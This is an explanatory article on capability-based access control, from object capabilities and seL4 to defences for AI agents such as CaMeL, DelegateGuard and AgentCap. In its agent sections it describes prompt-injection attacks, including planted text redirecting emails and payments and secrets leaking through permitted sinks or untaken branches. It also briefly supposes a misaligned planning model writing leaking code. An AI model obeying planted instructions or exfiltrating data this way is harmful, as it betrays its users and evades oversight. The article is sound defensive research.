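The name "capability" is confusing because Unix also has "POSIX capabilities", which are very different from a token for one file. They are a fixed set of flags, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by people who have built capability systems, advises readers to focus on the underlying ideas and not let the word mislead them.

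### How a program can come to hold a reference

Miller's dissertation, *Robust Composition*, extends the model from operating systems to programming languages. An object is code plus the references it holds, and it can affect other objects only by sending messages along those references. An object can acquire a reference in four ways. The examples come from a version of the open-source library's software built on this model.

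| Way | Example |
|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The release program holds a reference to the signing service from the moment the system first starts. |
| Parenthood | A build program creates a temporary folder and is the first to hold a reference to it. |
| Endowment | The build program creates a test runner that has a reference to the folder from the start. |
| Introduction | The build program sends a reference to the folder to a logging program that is already running. |

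The build program can introduce the folder and the logging program only if it already holds references to both and chooses to send one to the other. Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Messages can never create a link between two groups of objects that have none, so an analyst can rule out authority wherever there is no path. If a single object links the groups, its code determines what passes between them.

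The rules hold only if the programming language offers no other way to reach objects. C++ fails because a program can turn an arbitrary number into a pointer and so forge a reference. Java fails because any code can use certain system classes just by naming them, and some of those classes carry real authority. Someone who loads a stranger's Java code therefore can't withhold that authority simply by not passing it. Unix has the same weakness, since a program can make many system calls that its parent process never granted. On capability systems such as KeyKOS, which Hardy helped to build, a system call only lets a program use the tokens it already holds.

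The object-capability model doesn't protect plain data. Anyone who learns or works out a number, such as a private key, has it. The library's release program should therefore hold a reference to a service that signs files and never see the key. An attacker who takes over the release program can then have files signed while the break-in lasts but can't steal the key.

### Attenuation

A holder often wants to share less than it has. Attenuation means deriving a weaker token from a stronger one before passing it on. In a language with the right protections, this takes a few lines:

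```
function readOnly(file) {
  return () => file.read();
}
```

The function takes a full reference to a file and returns a new, smaller function that can only read it. Whoever receives the smaller function can call it but can't extract the variable `file` from it, and so can't write to the file. The smaller function is also a token, so its holder can wrap it again, perhaps to reveal only the first line. None of this requires an administrator or a new user account.

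The code is in JavaScript, which keeps such inner variables private, but hostile code might interfere in other ways. Google's Caja and Yahoo's ADsafe, two systems for running untrusted scripts on web pages, therefore restricted those scripts to a safer subset of the language.

Even a correct wrapper can give away too much. Suppose `file` is a folder, and reading it returns full references to the files inside. The recipient can't change the folder but can overwrite everything in it. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, worked out exactly when a read-only wrapper is safe. They call a value "low" if untrusted code can have it without being able to extract a direct reference to private data. For a memory location ℓ, they proved:

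∀ℓ. {⊤} !ℓ {x. lowval x} ⇒ {⊤} readonly ℓ {f. lowval f}

Here !ℓ means reading ℓ, and ⊤ means that nothing has to be true beforehand. The left side is the condition that whatever anyone reads from ℓ is low, and the right side is the conclusion that the wrapper f is then low too. The folder fails the condition.

Swasey and colleagues also proved a general theorem that if a verified program hands out only low values, no untrusted code linked to it can make the program's internal checks fail. They applied the theorem to more elaborate wrappers, including one that its maker can later switch off, and checked every step with the proof assistant Coq. The proofs establish that the patterns are sound in a small model language, but not that any particular browser implements them correctly.

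### Macaroons

Attenuation is harder between machines, because a reference sent over a network is only a string of bits. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014, in work at Google, as credentials that any holder can weaken without contacting the service that issued them. The service starts with a secret key K and an identifier, id. Each restriction, or caveat, gets a new signature:

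s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a text to produce a short code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose a maintainer of the library has a macaroon with signature s₀ that allows full access to the project's code host. The maintainer adds c₁, "read only", and c₂, "before 6 p.m. today", and gives a helper program id, c₁, c₂ and s₂. The helper can add more caveats, but to remove c₂ it would need s₁, which it never received and can't calculate. When the helper makes a request, the service recalculates the chain from K, compares the final signature with the one the helper sent, and checks that every caveat is true.

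Anyone who obtains a copy of a macaroon can use it, within its caveats. SPKI, an older system of signed certificates that Miller and colleagues discuss, also lets a holder give a copy to anybody. The object model's rule about introduction doesn't apply to these credentials, because a program that can send data to a stranger can also send its macaroons.

### Whether capability systems can confine a program

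The longest-running theoretical objection to capability systems is that they can't stop authority from spreading. In 1984, Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce the military's multilevel rules. Under those rules, a program with low clearance may not read highly classified data, and a program with high clearance may not write to anything at a lower level because it could leak secrets.

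In Boebert's attack, a low-clearance program legitimately holds a token for writing to a low-level block of memory, and stores a copy of the token in that block. A high-clearance program is allowed to read the block, so it can pick up the token and use it to write a secret there, where the first program can read it. Later papers cited the argument as proof that capability systems couldn't confine programs at all.

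Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if tokens can travel wherever data can. Nearly all capability systems keep the two apart, as the Chicago machine did. If the channel between the levels carries only data, the stored token never reaches the high-clearance program. They cite Shapiro and Weber's formal verification that systems with separate controls on data and tokens can enforce both confinement and the rule against writing down.

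Miller and Shapiro then showed that a few lines of ordinary code can provide such a channel. A simplified version of their "data diode" looks like this:

```
let value = 0;
const write = n => { if (Number.isInteger(n)) { value = n; } };
const read  = () => value;
```

The low-clearance program gets `write` and the high-clearance program gets `read`, so numbers can pass up to the high-clearance program but nothing can pass back down. The connections alone don't determine whether the diode might also pass a token along, but its code prevents this by accepting only integers.

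In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the full confinement problem, in which a customer wants to use a stranger's program on private data without the program leaking it. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator before wireless, when the buyer could see that no wires came out of the box. In their solution, the seller supplies only code, and a "factory" that both sides trust turns it into a running program whose only references are those the customer provides. The program can reach other objects only through references it already has, so it cannot reach the seller, and the customer never has to see the code.

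This answers the charge as Boebert put it, but within limits that Miller and Shapiro largely state themselves. They set aside covert channels, such as a program that signals a secret by how long it takes to reply. Their approach can confine a new program but not a service that is already running, which may have any number of existing connections. *Robust Composition* adds that everyone involved must trust a common platform. Between machines without a commonly trusted platform, a program can send its secret keys as data and nothing can prevent Boebert's attack, so his charge still holds for macaroons and similar credentials.

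### Practical objections

Most computers still rely mainly on access lists. Gutmann (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, argued that this is because the lists suit what people want. Users ask for rules, such as that only payroll staff and the employee concerned should see pay details, rather than for a particular mechanism. An access list expresses such a rule fairly directly. In another message, Gutmann (2015) dismissed the paper *Capability Myths Demolished* as carefully chosen examples with theoretical solutions that might not work in practice.

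*Access Control*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), supports part of the objection. When a system stores rights by row, it can be hard to find out which users have access to a given file, which makes incidents tedious to investigate. Access lists have the opposite weakness, since finding everything one user can reach may mean checking millions of files. Anderson also describes a case where tokens worked better. Hospitals wanted nurses to see the records of patients on their own wards. Early systems used access lists, so every decision required a query to the staff and patient databases, and a fault in either could endanger patients. The hospitals solved this by giving nurses cards carrying certificates for particular wards.

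Rob Meijer replied on the mailing list that access lists come from a time when people trusted the software on a shared machine but not the other users, and that the reverse is mostly true now. Leichter (2015) doubted this history and thought the designers of Unix and Windows had simply extended what they already had. Frantz (2015) pointed to still older systems, whose designers assumed that users were running code they had written themselves. That assumption is false for almost everyone today. Access lists work reasonably well for deciding which people may see something, as in Gutmann's payroll rule, but poorly for limiting what a program may do on a person's behalf, as in the case of Hardy's compiler.

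The difficulty of adopting capability systems is a more serious obstacle. Langley (2005), in *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, judged the earlier systems excellent but thought the barrier to entry was too high. Mixing the old and new approaches is a possible compromise, though Hardy warned that some systems that tried it got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

*Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes an extension that adds capabilities to Unix. The FreeBSD operating system has included it since version 9. A Unix program already refers to its open files by number, much as Dennis and Van Horn's programs referred to entries in a list. Capsicum attaches detailed rights to those numbers and adds a "capability mode", in which a process has no access to global namespaces, according to Help Net Security's *Capsicum*. A program can open the files it needs,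 enter this mode, and then use only what it already holds or receives from another program. An attacker who takes over the program after that can't open anything else by name.

Watson and colleagues adapted several FreeBSD utilities and the Chromium browser in this way. Programs that don't use Capsicum work as before, so developers can convert them one at a time. Capsicum Linux's *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015) describes this as much easier than rewriting everything for a pure capability system. Gradual conversion largely answers Langley's objection, but every unconverted program keeps its ambient authority.

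The operating-system kernel seL4 takes the purer approach, letting programs reach memory, devices and each other only through capability tokens. The kernel is small enough that people can prove how it behaves. In 2009, Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Two years later, Sewell and colleagues proved that a program running on it can change only what the distribution of tokens allows. The proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware behaves as documented. They are strong evidence, at least for the mechanism, against Gutmann's suggestion that the theory might not work in practice.

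seL4 enforces whatever distribution of tokens it starts with, even a careless one. In the payroll example, somebody still has to turn "nobody outside payroll" into a set of tokens and update it as staff come and go.

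## Narrow capabilities for AI agents

A token system like seL4's limits what a program can do even after an attacker has taken it over. An agent whose model has just read a bug report containing malicious instructions is in roughly the same position. Several research groups have applied the same idea to agents. In their designs, the model only proposes actions, and a reference monitor outside the model checks each proposal against fixed rules and allows or refuses it.

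Most agents have no separate monitor to check the actions the model proposes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AGENTCAP* that an agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session, so planted text only has to redirect an agent that already has permission to act, without defeating any security check. With a monitor in place, planted text can still mislead the model, but the resulting proposal has to pass the same rules as any other.

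The monitor must cover every route by which data can leave. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) list tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to shared memory and requests to create helper agents. They also want network rules that stop an agent from opening its own internet connection, because the monitor can't block requests that bypass it.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a system that uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never reads untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this split in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt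 injection attacks* (2025) explains how CaMeL fixes a weakness in that pattern.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes has added a line telling any AI that reads them to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python, along these lines:

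```
notes   = get_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name    = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
doc     = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

1. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
2. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The planted line works, and the model returns the attacker's address. The interpreter stores it in `address`, together with the labels of the notes it came from. The privileged model never reads it.
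3. The interpreter gets the document's name in the same way and fetches the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.
4. Before calling `send_email`, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool, a short Python function that checks the arguments and their labels. The policy might accept only addresses from a trusted source, or only people who may already read the attachment. The attacker's address fails both tests, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user to approve it.

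Without labels and policies, the document would go to the attacker. Splitting the models stops planted text from adding a tool call to the plan, but not from changing a value that the plan already uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms this with machine-checked proofs about small formal models of such agents. It also finds that an attacker who can see the arguments of a refused request may learn something about the private notes, but that seeing only which tool the system refused is harmless.

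The policy can also block legitimate requests. Bob's real address comes from the same notes as the fake one, so a rule that accepts only trusted sources blocks both. If Bob doesn't already have access to the document, the second rule also blocks his real address, and the user has to step in.

### Labels on data and tokens for action

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's "capabilities" as two kinds of label on every value. Sources record where the value came from, and Readers specify who may have it. Unlike capability tokens, these labels don't authorise anyone to do anything. The program can request any tool by name, and the policy allows or blocks the call based on the labels.

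A program that loses a token can do less, but if a value loses its "untrusted" label, the policies treat it as safe and let the program do more with it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a fault in CaMeL's interpreter that dropped this label. When a program inserted an untrusted value into fixed text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted.

They also found that secrets can escape through code that doesn't run. A simplified version looks like this:

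```
tmp, rich = True, True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "yes")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the second line sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. The interpreter then skips the assignment in the third line, so `rich` stays true without a secret label, and the policy allows the email. The outsider therefore receives an email exactly when the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL also retries failed programs in an outer loop that doesn't track labels, and an attacker could use this loop to extract a longer secret one bit at a time. Planted text can't easily put such code into the plan, since the privileged model doesn't read that text, but a misaligned privileged model could write the code unprompted.

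*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses real object capabilities. The agent writes its actions as Scala 3 programs, and the compiler checks which capabilities each part of a program can use before the program runs. To read files, for example, a program requests access to one folder and receives a capability that works only inside a marked block of code. The compiler rejects any program that tries to carry the capability out of the block.

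The agent's program receives secret files in a sealed wrapper. It can transform the contents only with functions that hold no tokens, which can't write a file or send a message. If the program prints the secret, the user sees the text on a separate channel, while the agent's model receives only asterisks. A trusted local model can summarise the file, but the summary stays in the wrapper too.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials on each of two models, using planted instructions and openly malicious requests. Neither model leaked a secret with the wrapper, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Agents writing typed programs performed about as well as agents making ordinary tool calls. They did slightly better on a customer-service benchmark, and on a set of real software repairs one model solved 41.7% instead of 43.3%. However, the wrapper protects only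 files that someone has marked as secret, and the compiler can't check other programs that the agent starts.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with attacks planted in the data that the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. Later tests support this claim for security, but CaMeL left many tasks incomplete. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59.

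The policies cause much of the drop in performance. The table combines banking results from Garby and colleagues, who ran each of 16 tasks three times, with Slack results from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). None of the tasks included attacks.

| Tasks and model | Completed with policies off | Completed with policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
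| Slack, Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack, GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

Even with policies off, CaMeL has to plan without seeing any results, and better models seem to cope with that more easily. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. A better model can't do much about the limits the policies impose, because some tasks require what the policies forbid. For example, a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file wants untrusted text to determine a payment.

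The policies stop attacks that splitting the models doesn't. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool that a sensible plan for the task would never call, so splitting the models is normally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contains the tool that the attacker wants. With policies on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished. Without them, a few attacks succeeded, including two from the first group. In those two, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file.

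CaMeL also uses more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o with CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task as it did without a defence.

Later systems have tried to reduce the loss of useful work or extend the method. In Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, the planning model can approve particular untrusted data in its plan before reading any of it. With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing a payment request in a file that the user had told the agent to obey. The approvals recover useful work by letting the planning model waive a rule, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing stops it from approving too much.

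CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before it runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It caught all seven unsafe plans in a security-operations test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. It can't check facts that emerge only during the run, such as who currently has access to a file, so CaMeL's ordinary checks remain in place.

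Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL for teams of agents. It keeps instructions and untrusted data apart when one agent calls another. Attacks in their multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. None of these tests used data policies.

Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen are harder to fit into this design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for what might appear on the screen. The best version kept up to 57% of a frontier model's usual performance. A policy for `send_email` can check the recipient, but a click is only a pair of coordinates whose effect depends on what is under the pointer. An attacker can therefore disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice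 and get the agent to click it without adding any step to the plan.

### DelegateGuard and delegated work

CaMeL's rules mainly follow the data. DelegateGuard, by Tran-Truong and colleagues, also tracks which agent holds the authority to act, who gave it that authority and whether anyone has since withdrawn it. Suppose the library agent asks a helper agent to format a review of some code. The helper gets an unforgeable identifier tied to a grant, which the researchers write as

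G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

| Part | Meaning | Possible value for the helper |
|---|---|---|
| h | The agent that holds the grant | The formatting agent |
| p | The purpose | review/format |
| L | Kinds of data it may handle | Source code, review notes |
| O | Operations it may perform | Transform, transmit |
| S | Sinks it may send to | The project's review page |
| d | How many further levels of delegation it may create | 0 |
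| r | Whether someone has revoked the grant | No |

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor applies this test, where the subscript a marks the details of the action:

h_a = h, p_a ⪯ p, o_a ∈ O, L_a ⊆ L, s_a ∈ S, and no grant in the chain is revoked

The symbol ⪯ means that one purpose falls within another, as "review/format" falls within "review". All six conditions must hold. If planted text causes the helper to try to send the review to an outside web address, the monitor blocks the request because that address isn't in S. The grant is less portable than an ordinary object capability, since another agent that copies the identifier fails the test on h.

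An agent may pass on authority only by attenuation. If its own grant is G and the new one is G′, the monitor requires

p′ ⪯ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d

The monitor also refuses to create the new grant if anyone has revoked the old one or d is zero. No step can add a sink, so no helper in a chain can gain one that the first grant lacked. Revoking a grant also disables every grant made from it, so a helper that resumes after the user has cancelled the task can't finish it.

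Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of work: sorting email, scheduling, summarising contracts, reviewing code and writing customer notes. They tried each with three arrangements of agents and with the planted text in three places, which made 45 attacked runs, and added 45 runs without attacks. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked confidential data from 38 to 9, and all 45 runs without attacks still succeeded with the monitor on.

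The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that follows planted instructions very readily. Stronger models would probably leak less often without a monitor. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against undefended Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, although they warn that attacks outside the benchmark might still succeed against GPT-5.5. The reduction from 38 leaks to 9 therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much a frontier model would benefit. The 9 remaining leaks depend less on the model. In a smaller check with models of up to 72 billion parameters, 11–20% of attacks still leaked data, always through the same sink.

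A simple allow-list of sinks does as well as DelegateGuard against ordinary leaks. In a separate set of 26 attacks, data leaked in three with either defence. DelegateGuard stopped the helper from completing any of five cancelled tasks, whereas the allow-list let it complete all five because the sink was still on the list. DelegateGuard also stopped all five attempts to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted sink, which the allow-list let through.

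### A limit on monitors that ignore content

All nine remaining leaks occurred in code review, where the agent is supposed to post comments that outsiders can read. The agent was attacked in nine runs of each kind of work, so every attack on code review succeeded.

Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that any monitor of this type has the same problem. Their Proposition 1 covers monitors that decide based on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but not on a message's content or length. If a valid grant lets an agent send messages to a place that outsiders can read, the monitor will let the agent send any secret there.

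To prove this, suppose the monitor permits a harmless review comment. If the secret replaces the comment's text while the holder, purpose, declared labels, operation and sink stay the same, then nothing the monitor checks has changed, so it must permit the new comment too. Anyone who can read the page then has the secret.

The proof holds only if the secret has the same labels as the harmless text. In the attacks on code review, the agent declared its own labels and could leave one out. If a trusted component attached the labels, as CaMeL's interpreter does, the monitor could refuse any comment containing a forbidden kind of data. The proposition would still apply to data that the agent is allowed to use in a comment. For example, an agent that needs details of an unpublished flaw to write a useful review could reveal too many of them.

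One response is to check the content, but a crude check blocks too much. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried a filter that stopped any message containing the secret. It prevented every leak in their tests of complete workflows, but only 20% of ordinary tasks succeeded, because legitimate messages to the user also contained confidential data. Another response is to make the sink private. When the researchers treated every permitted sink as internal, the leaks disappeared. The agent could post its comments to a private queue for the library's maintainers to read before publishing, but the maintainers would lose much of the time the agent saves.

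### AgentCap, Progent and MiniScope

A monitor's results depend heavily on who writes its rules. In AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, developers write the rules by hand for each application. An agent needs a signed token for every tool call. In the banking application, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must first hold a token for checking the balance, and must declare its purpose as either paying a bill or sending a payment. The model declares this purpose itself, so the declaration doesn't prove what the model is trying to do.

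Checking the recipient gives more protection. The policy marks the user's request and certain fields as trusted, and AgentCap refuses a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. This stops a confused deputy from using a valid payment right on an attacker's behalf.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. It lowered the completion of ordinary tasks by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. This is a far better balance between security and task completion than CaMeL's. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the rules before testing and included nothing about particular attacks, but they wrote them after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. A company deploying a general assistant can't read its users' future requests, so its rules would probably fit less well.

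Progent, by Shi and colleagues, uses the agent's own model to generate the rules for each task, so developers don't have to write them. But the generated rules often block legitimate calls because they allow only the values the model predicted. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent and AgentCap with GPT-4o, Progent completed 68% of ordinary tasks and AgentCap 78%. Progent also let through more attacks. In the SecureClaw comparison, Progent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks against it succeeded.

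MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, gives agents permissions specific to a task. It too restricts the agent's tools from outside the model.

Other rule-based monitors have had modest effects on task completion. Agents completed about as many AgentDojo tasks with *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that keeps track of earlier actions, as they did with no policy. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which adds controls on delegation, reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

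### What agent products provide

Commercial agents mostly use broader controls. According to Odersky and colleagues, users often give coding agents access to a whole project folder, which may include passwords and keys. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode run agent-written code in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the code can reach.

A sandbox helps protect the rest of the machine from code that tries to damage it, but it doesn't track what happens to data inside the permitted area. If an agent may read a private file and may also contact its cloud-hosted model, it can send the file to the model without crossing the sandbox's boundary. Odersky and colleagues recommend combining a sandbox with finer controls such as TACIT.

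Products can also limit the agent's credentials. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, MCP's authorisation rules tie each access token to a particular server, so an agent can't use a calendar's token on a bank's server. The standard doesn't specify which calls the agent may make for a given task, or whether an argument may come from untrusted text. Developers have to add those limits themselves.

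Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Policy checks a running agent's actions against rules written in a separate language called Cedar. Odersky and colleagues consider this little better than an access list, because the rules can't express a requirement such as "this calculation may not send anything anywhere".

Many products also ask the user to confirm risky actions. This lets the person who knows the task decide, but people who see too many requests tend to approve them all. Debenedetti and colleagues say this fatigue also limits CaMeL. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Confirmation probably works best when it is rare. Tran-Truong and colleagues would require confirmation, or a rule set by the organisation, only when a grant needs a new external sink.

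### Writing the right grant

A monitor enforces the permissions it is given, even if they were granted carelessly. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by adding one "convenience" web address to the permitted sinks and leaving the monitor unchanged. After the change, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, compared with none under the original grant.

When the researchers made the grant too narrow by leaving out the permission to transmit, every ordinary task failed, which a developer would notice at once. With the extra web address, every ordinary task succeeded, so normal use would not reveal the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies here too, but only to what the grant leaves out, so the default no longer blocks a sink once someone has added it.

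Small errors in a rule can let attacks through. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a gate that checked tool arguments named "recipient", "to", "account", "target" and "email". AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate missed all three. Some of the attacks that still worked against AgentCap with GPT-4o also exploited omissions in the policy, such as an argument that nobody had marked as sensitive. Others aimed only to change the agent's written reply, which a monitor on tool calls doesn't check.

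Software can find some of these errors in advance. AgentCap includes an analyser that looks for conflicting rules and dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading private data and sending messages outside. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another prohibited.

However, the analyser can't determine what the user wants. Siu and colleagues list four conditions for a secure action: the agent must be pursuing an authorised goal, the action must serve that goal, the instruction must come from an authorised source, and the data must stay within its permitted boundaries. Labels and grants help with the last two conditions. The first two depend on the user's intention and on which text led the model to act. Siu and colleagues describe ideal functions for working these out, but don't claim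 that anyone can build them perfectly.

Developers therefore have to guess what a task will need. For the library agent, a reasonable first grant might let it read bug reports, edit a separate copy of the code, run tests and send comments to a private queue. It would exclude the signing service and the main copy of the source, because the nightly release program publishes whatever is in the main copy. If the maintainers later find merging every small change by hand too slow, they may give the agent write access to the main copy. The agent's work would then go more smoothly, but anyone who can mislead the agent could change what users install.

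## Ambient authority in agents and in weights

Few people who install an agent grant it permissions separately for each task, so it usually runs with access that its user or operator already had. This is ambient authority, because the agent only has to name a file or a payee and the action succeeds under the account's existing permissions.

### How agents acquire it

An operating system treats a coding agent like any other program its user starts. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, describe it as a process that can open command shells, rewrite folders and make network connections under its operator's identity. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted programs to start with no access, but a newly installed coding agent starts with access to the user's files, saved credentials and network connection. It then reads repositories and bug reports that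 strangers can edit. An attacker who plants text there doesn't need to supply malicious software, because the machine already has tools such as curl, which sends data over the network. A list of approved commands gives less protection than it seems to, because even the search tool find has an option that runs any other program.

Many saved credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sums this up as "possession implies usability". The holder can use everything the token covers, regardless of whose request led to that use. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, says that broad or long-lived permissions make tool-using agents riskier. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that an attacker could copy a token from an agent or tool and use it elsewhere.

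Agents also mix together the parties they deal with. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), they hold the operator's credentials, act as users and read untrusted content, all in one context. The paper gives an example:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the emails contains text asking for a payment.
3. The agent passes this on to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the job was read-only.
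4. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service makes the payment.

The payment service can establish which program called it, but not that a line in an email prompted the call.

In Hardy's story, the dangerous request was an explicit file name from a known user. In the invoice example it is a sentence in a document, and whether the agent obeys depends on the wording and partly on chance. *Proof-of-Continuity* has a definition of the confused deputy that covers both cases. A user U confuses a deputy D over a privilege (o, r), meaning the right r over the object o, when

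(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of a request from U. For the invoices, U is whoever wrote the email, o is the company's bank account and r is the right to pay from it. An administrator can check the two conditions on privileges against a table of permissions. "As a consequence" is much harder to check. A programmer can trace a file name through a compiler's code, but Siu and colleagues point out that nothing states explicitly which input caused an agent's action. Someone has to infer it from the workings of the neural network.

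### Exposing a tool and authorising its use

The software that developers use to build agents rarely makes up for this. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three such toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check on the values in a tool call after the model proposes the call and before the tool runs.

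All three kits let the developer choose which tools the model can call. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", though these tools are not capability tokens. None of the kits checks by default whether a particular call, with its values, is allowed. LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model gives, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. Either can require human approval if the developer sets it up. Stripe's kit also has a list of permitted actions and a key with restricted rights. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer and payment the model chooses. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks.

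Checking the form of a tool call's arguments can't show whether the call is authorized, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as the merchant's. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a LangChain payment tool connected to an imitation merchant system. The test used a fixed output, standing in for a misled model's, that proposed changing the merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

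Because the output was fixed, this test shows what the software does after a model has been misled, but not how often models are misled. For that, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark of 27 models. The 12 cheaper models, the kind a company might use for high-volume work, attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which tried every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did.

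Whether a model attempts a forbidden call depends heavily on how the attacker presents the request. The next table gives the share of trials in which each of three models attempted one, first when the planted text asked for the call crudely and then when the text made it look like a necessary part of the user's task.

| Model | Crude request | Request disguised as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
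| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 46% |

These are rates of attempted theft, because the test software blocked every real payment or leak. They come from one researcher's set of single-turn attacks and predate the current frontier models. They still suggest that testing an agent only with obvious attacks would give its developer false confidence.

The developer chooses an agent's tools before the agent has read anything, so that choice doesn't determine on whose behalf the agent uses them, even if a stronger model makes fewer bad calls. If a shop's agent has a refund tool, both the manager's instruction and a sentence in a customer's email can lead to a refund. Removing the tool would stop the manager from using it too.

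Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a reference monitor that checks the values in each call. The tool must be in the operator's policy, restricted arguments such as account numbers must be on an allow-list, and payments must stay below a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that limits accidental repeats. ScopeGate refuses any other call. The policy must never come from a model's output, because the text that corrupts a call could then corrupt the policy too.

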